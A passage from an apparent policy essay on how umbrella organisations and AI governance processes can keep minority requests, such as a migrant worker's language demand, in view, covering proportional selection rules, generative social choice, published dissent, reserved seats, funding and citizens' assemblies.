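A public exercise can also be easier to check than an umbrella organisation's consultation. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and the code they used to build the constitution, so anyone can recalculate the scores with a different cut-off. Umbrella organisations rarely publish who objected to a draft or who never replied.

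But individuals seldom stay involved for long. In Gelauff's data, half of the participants spent less than about four minutes on their first visit, and only 8.5% are known to have returned, though the true figure could be higher because Polis may not recognise returning visitors. A European standard takes years to develop. If its drafters reword a clause in the third year, the people who voted on it in the first year will probably never hear about the change, while ETUC's expert may be present when it is made.

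Members of the public also lack the technical knowledge for some decisions. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a model's architecture, or basic design, which affects how easily people can understand its decisions and how much energy it uses. The public may care about both, but the choice of architecture is usually too specialised for a public vote. A specialist organisation could keep track of the choice and point out when a design would make explanations harder to provide.

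Individuals are weakest when they want to challenge what happened to their input. Corporate Europe Observatory could take its complaint about JTC 21 to the European Ombudsman, and Access Now could resign publicly from the Partnership on AI. Someone who voted on 38 statements in 2023 had no comparable way to object to the cut-off the researchers set, and one person's withdrawal from a survey would not make the news.

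In the 2023 experiment, Mirela's request would have faced many of the same risks as in her union. She would have had to live in the United States and pass the screening test. Her statement asking for answers in the user's own language would then have needed support from large numbers of people who already spoke the chatbot's language. The researchers might also have merged it with the statement about being "easily understandable", almost exactly as the umbrella organisation's secretariat did.

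A union federation could avoid some of these problems by using the same tools itself. It could draw a sample of hotel workers, including non-union workers, and question them in their own languages. Its expert could then take the results to the committee and defend them throughout the drafting. The federation would still need a way to stop the most popular requests from crowding out Mirela's.

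## Procedures meant to keep minority positions in view

When an organisation keeps only the statements with the most supporters, popular requests crowd out minority ones. Voting theorists have devised alternative rules that guarantee some representation to any large enough group whose members agree on something.

### Proportional selection

The basic guarantee is justified representation. Suppose n people are choosing k statements, and each person may approve as many as they like. A group is entitled to representation if it has at least n/k members who all approve the same statement. The final list satisfies justified representation if at least one member of every such group approves a statement on the list.

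In an invented example, 100 hotel workers choose five demands about AI, so n/k, the number of workers per demand, is 20. Twenty of the workers are migrants who approve only one demand.

| Demand | Approvals from the other 80 | Approvals from the 20 migrants | Five highest totals | Proportional list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit monitoring | 80 | 0 | Chosen | Chosen |
| Keep records of AI decisions | 78 | 0 | Chosen | Chosen |
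| Have a person review dismissals | 76 | 0 | Chosen | Chosen |
| Test systems for errors | 75 | 0 | Chosen | Chosen |
| Tell workers when AI is in use | 72 | 0 | Chosen | Left out |
| Explain decisions in the worker's language | 0 | 20 | Left out | Chosen |

Choosing the five demands with the most approvals leaves a fifth of the workers with none of the demands they approve. A simple proportional method first picks the most popular demand, which is limits on monitoring, and sets aside the 80 people who approve it. It then picks the language demand, the most popular among the remaining 20. The other three places go to the remaining demands with the most approvals among all the workers. The approvals for the chosen demands add up to 329 instead of 381, a fall of 14%.

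The example is artificial, because migrant workers would probably want limits on monitoring too. If even one of the 20 approved that demand, the first list would satisfy justified representation and the language demand could be dropped again. The rule protects groups that would otherwise get nothing, but a disadvantaged subgroup usually shares most of its constituency's interests and so would usually get something anyway. The rule also does little on long lists. The 2023 constitution experiment chose 95 ideas that were popular in both of its groups, and almost everyone must have agreed with at least one.

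In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) proposed a stricter version that uses ratings instead of approvals. It assigns each person to one statement on the list, with the same number of people per statement. The list fails if at least n/k people all rate some other statement at or above a certain level and all rate their assigned statements below it. If the 20 migrants rate the language demand 6 out of 6 and everything else 4 or less, a list without that demand fails, even though they quite like limits on monitoring.

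A group's size still matters under this version. Ten workers out of 100 would have a claim on a list of ten demands but not on a list of five. People can also misstate their views. Under the simple method, the migrants could pretend to oppose limits on monitoring so that they still counted as unrepresented, and any other group could do the same. In an open online vote, someone with enough fake accounts could create a group large enough to have a claim.

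Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, tested the basic rule, justified representation, on comments about American campus protests. The comments came from two sessions of about 300 people each on Remesh, an online discussion tool. For each of ten questions, the researchers chose eight comments. When they chose the most approved comments, 18% of participants approved none of the eight, and the lists satisfied the rule on only three questions. Enforcing the rule cut the share of participants who approved none to 5%, and reduced the total number of approvals by only about 5%. The drop in approvals was small because one or two comments were always enough to satisfy the rule. However, each participant had voted on only a few comments, and Remesh had predicted the rest of their votes.

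### Statements written by AI

These rules choose from statements people have already written. Fish and colleagues wanted to choose from every statement that anyone could write, so they used a language model, GPT-4o, to predict how each person would rate a new statement and to draft statements for groups of like-minded people. The procedure looks for a draft that n/k people would all rate highly, adds it to the list, sets aside the n/k people it suits best, and repeats the search with everyone else.

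In August 2024, researchers asked 100 Americans about abortion policy and produced five statements from their answers. A new sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 of them to each statement so as to maximise the average rating. Eighty-four said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

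That is impressive, but a much simpler method did almost as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements, 78 people were in the top two categories. They also looked for groups whose members would all have preferred the same statement from the other list. The largest such group had five members for the researchers' list and nine for the simpler method's, and a violation would have required 20. Abortion may also be an easy subject for this method, because most people already know their view and the main camps are familiar, whereas a request like Mirela's is harder to anticipate.

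*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes generative social choice as the only method of its kind so far with a provable guarantee of representation. The proof assumes that the model predicts ratings and drafts statements perfectly, but when Fish and colleagues tested it on pairs of differing ratings, it ordered 87% of them correctly. A participant could also hide instructions to the model in an answer. The researchers therefore suggest a final vote on the model's list of statements alongside statements that participants wrote themselves, which would reveal any large group the model had overlooked.

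In a follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) proved a weaker guarantee that holds even when the model makes mistakes. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit. If nine people out of ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length satisfy justified representation but make opinion look evenly divided. Under a word limit, the nine would get 90% of the words. An umbrella organisation could apply this to a 1,000-word position paper, giving a group with 20% of the members control of 200 words.

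The researchers tested the method on three sets of drug reviews and on comments about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. It scored better on average than four alternatives on all four datasets. But the scores came from GPT-4o, because they could not ask the people who had written the comments.

To save time, an organisation might ask a chatbot to summarise its members' replies. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries by 18 models and found that they covered minority opinions less well than others. For one test, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each person whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. The summaries represented people who said it did less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. These gaps are small, and the scores came from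 another AI model trained on human ratings.

The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, and the summaries covered most of these less well too. The people who held these opinions barely overlapped with those who felt alone in their view. Many who felt alone had written something common, and many with an unusual view did not realise it. Asking members whether they hold a minority view is therefore a poor way to find requests like Mirela's.

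The more careful methods require a lot of computation, which limits their use. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that generative social choice needs many calls to a language model, making it impractical for generating every chatbot answer. This is less of a problem for a federation that writes a few position papers a year.

People also disagree about what makes a summary fair. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) suggests using proportional methods to decide which sides of a political question a chatbot should cover, but then aiming for an answer that each side approves of equally. This gives a small side more than its proportional share. Equal treatment makes sense for an answer that both sides have to trust, but in a report on what members think, it would mislead officials about how many members hold each view.

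A proportional list can contain statements that contradict each other, and a standard or a model can't follow both. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that models therefore need "meta-principles" about how to balance conflicting values. Somebody has to write those principles too, and the same groups could be outvoted again.

### Publishing disagreement

An organisation that can take only one position can still publish the views of those who lost. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other civil society groups, did so when it adopted an opinion on AI at work in January 2025. The majority wanted new rules to close gaps in workers' protection. The employers thought existing law was enough and proposed a complete alternative text. According to the EESC, the opinion passed by 142 votes to 103, with 14 abstentions.

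The employers' counter-opinion lost by 136 votes to 112, but the committee attached it to the opinion because its rules require this when a rejected counter-opinion gets more than a quarter of the votes (EESC, 2025). The amendment paper, *Pro-worker artificial intelligence* (EESC, 2025), also lists the members who proposed the text. An official can therefore see how large the minority was, who led it and what it wanted. The vote does not show that the two sides agreed on some points. In its summary of the counter-opinion, the EESC Employers' Group (2025) supported training and social dialogue (talks between employers and unions), as did the majority.

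This is a good working example, but employers rarely struggle to be heard. With 259 members voting or abstaining, a counter-opinion needed more than 60 votes. Twenty members speaking for migrants or disabled people could have voted together and still had none of their text recorded. The rule also requires a complete alternative opinion, which takes staff to write.

The 26-member Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, made up of legislators, company representatives, advocates and academics, reviewed the state's 2024 law on AI in important decisions, such as hiring. Its *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorts proposed changes into four categories, from "apparent consensus" to "firm disagreement". The last category includes changes to companies' duty of care, the exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees and the right to appeal against a decision.

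This format would suit an umbrella organisation because it covers disputes without anybody having to win a quarter of the votes. But it mostly attributes views to industry or public interest groups as a whole, so a reader cannot tell whether a union and a civil rights group disagreed. The format also did not resolve the disputes, and the legislature postponed the law in August 2025.

Groups have good reasons to avoid showing their divisions. Officials treat consensus as a sign that the members stand behind a position. Opponents can quote the dissenters, or work out which members would settle for less and make an offer that satisfies only them. A weak group has more to lose from visible division than a strong one, since unity may be its main bargaining asset. This may also be why members of the Commission's expert groups rarely attach dissenting opinions.

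An umbrella organisation could reduce the risk by publishing numbers without names, or by waiting until the negotiations are over. At a minimum, it could publish how many members it asked, how many replied and how many objected. In the earlier example of silence, this would have read "30 asked, 12 replied, 10 in favour", which nobody could have mistaken for the support of 28 members. A secretariat could still make the figures look better by counting a mass email as a consultation, or by asking only members who are likely to agree.

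None of these procedures would have helped Mirela, because no member union had opposed her request and so there was no dissent to record. She needs a list of requests that the organisation received and did not take up. The list would probably take up a page or two and do little harm to unity, because leaving a request out for lack of time doesn't mean that members are divided over it. But it could only include requests that had reached the secretariat, so it would miss any that a local representative had reduced to a tick in a box.

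### Reserving attention and seats

Strolovitch proposed "affirmative advocacy" to counter the neglect she measured, arguing that organisations should give disadvantaged subgroups extra attention to offset the biases against them. In her 2007 book she recommended rules that set aside resources for these subgroups' issues, and staff and boards that include their members. She also wanted national organisations to build closer ties with local ones, and to persuade better-off members that their interests depend on those of worse-off members.

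The evidence that these practices work is thin. Many of the organisations she studied had already adopted some of them and still neglected disadvantaged subgroups. The organisations might have done worse without them, but a survey at one point in time cannot show that. Organisations that adopt such practices probably care more about the problem to begin with.

Better evidence on reserved posts comes from Indian village councils, where the law reserved a third of the leadership posts for women and officials chose the councils at random. In a 2004 study of 265 councils, the economists Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo found that women leaders invested more in the things women had asked for, such as drinking water in West Bengal. Because the councils were chosen at random, the reservation must have made the difference. But these women led their councils, and someone with a single seat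 on a board of 20 has much less power.

The Colorado General Assembly (2024) reserved one seat on the state's task force for an organisation that advocates for people who have experienced algorithmic discrimination, and another for someone whom a coalition of unions recommended by consensus. The unions authorised their representative by choosing that person themselves, while the state's governor appointed the other. People who have experienced algorithmic discrimination have no joint body that could have made the choice. Each group had one of the 26 seats.

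Reserving part of the agenda for minority members might help them more than reserving a seat. Bachmann and colleagues discuss "temporal fairness", the idea of balancing interests over a series of decisions when not every decision can satisfy everyone. A union federation that takes up 20 AI issues over four years could let the organisations of migrant workers choose two of them, whatever the other members thought. Mirela's request would then not have to compete with limits on surveillance for a place on the agenda.

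A federation could game this target by doing little on the reserved issues. It could sign two joint letters and report that it had met the target, which would repeat the symbolic support Strolovitch found. Counting staff hours would be a better test. Leaders could also relabel issues they already favoured, for example by presenting payment for training data as a measure for poor freelancers. This is harder if the migrants' organisations choose the issues themselves. But a subgroup without an organisation has nobody to make the choice, and its members may not all want the same thing.

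### Money and time

A reserved seat is of little use to someone who can't afford to attend. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament raised a similar problem with the Commission's expert groups, complaining that the Commission had not committed itself to balanced representation, including of NGOs, which often need financial support to take part properly.

| Measure | What it provides | What it leaves unsolved |
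|---|---|---|
| Paying participants | Fares and lost wages | The reading and drafting between meetings |
| Core grants | A permanent specialist | Dependence on the funder |
| Longer deadlines | Time to ask members | Members with nobody free to answer |

If a meeting costs €250 per person in travel and lost wages, €100,000 would send 40 hotel workers to ten meetings each or employ one expert for a year. An organisation that can afford only one should probably choose the workers while a committee is deciding what to cover, because they know what it is like to have software score them. Once the committee is arguing over wording, an expert who knows which clause to change is more useful.

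Longer deadlines are the least burdensome of these procedures. An umbrella organisation might need eight weeks to translate a draft, let members discuss it and combine their answers, while a company needs one week. If the deadline is six weeks, the organisation skips the discussion. Extending it to ten weeks leaves time for one and gives the company little advantage. But the delay can hurt the people a rule is meant to protect, and it conflicts with the EU's plan to speed up standard-setting.

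Organisations depend most on a funder that gives them core grants, as the Annex III organisations do on the Commission. Several funders, or grants that run for many years, would reduce this dependence. So would an independent body that distributed the money, although whoever appointed its members would still have some influence.

California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates energy companies, reimburses consumer groups for the cost of participating if they made a "substantial contribution" to one of its decisions. The companies' customers bear the cost. This creates a public record of whose arguments mattered, which outsiders cannot find out about JTC 21. But groups have to pay their own costs first and wait to be reimbursed, so the scheme favours those with savings. The commission also judges whether an argument contributed, which gives groups a reason to make arguments it is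 likely to accept.

All these payments go to people or groups that already know about the process. A data labeller in Nairobi who has never heard of a committee would not apply to it for travel money.

### Citizens set priorities and specialists write the text

Random selection can reach people who would never apply. But citizens chosen by lot lack technical knowledge and serve for only a few weekends. In a mixed design, the citizens would set the priorities, and specialised organisations would turn these into technical text and defend it.

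No one seems to have fully tried this on AI. Taiwan's 2024 deliberation came closest, but officials and legislators, not independent organisations, wrote the law that followed. France tried something similar on climate policy, which is at least as technical. In 2019 and 2020, 150 citizens chosen by lot produced 149 proposals, and a committee of legal experts helped them put many of these into legal language. President Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three and the government weakened others. When the citizens met again in early 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

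Turning citizens' wishes into legal text was therefore possible, and most of the loss came afterwards. The final meeting was useful because it let the citizens judge the result publicly, which people who vote in an online exercise can rarely do. A specialised organisation that had worked on the text could also have kept lobbying for it.

For AI, Bachmann and colleagues suggest letting people decide which tests a system must pass before anyone may use it, and what score it needs. People could choose a few tests by a proportional rule and set each pass mark at the median of the numbers they propose. Engineers would then work out how to measure the result. Bachmann and colleagues say that choosing tests and pass marks together, with guarantees of fairness, is still an open problem.

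The median is hard to manipulate, but for the same reason it can leave a minority with no influence on the result. Suppose 80 of 100 people would accept a system that wrongly penalises 5% of workers, and the 20 people most at risk would accept only 1%. The median is 5%. It stays at 5% if the 20 exaggerate and demand 0.1%, but also if they are right to be more worried than the rest.

Specialists can also change the citizens' meaning as they write, just as a secretariat can when it shortens a sentence. The best safeguard is to show the citizens the draft before it becomes final. The confidentiality rules for European AI standards would prevent this until the public enquiry, so an organisation that wanted to use this design in JTC 21 would first have to get those rules changed.

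Selection by lot can also miss small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random panel of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of its members. Organisers can invite extra members, but only if they already know that the group exists and that its members might want something different. Bachmann and colleagues accept that formal rules cannot replace identifying marginalised people and giving them power. In Mirela's case, someone would have to visit the hotels with an interpreter before the organisers drew up the invitation list.
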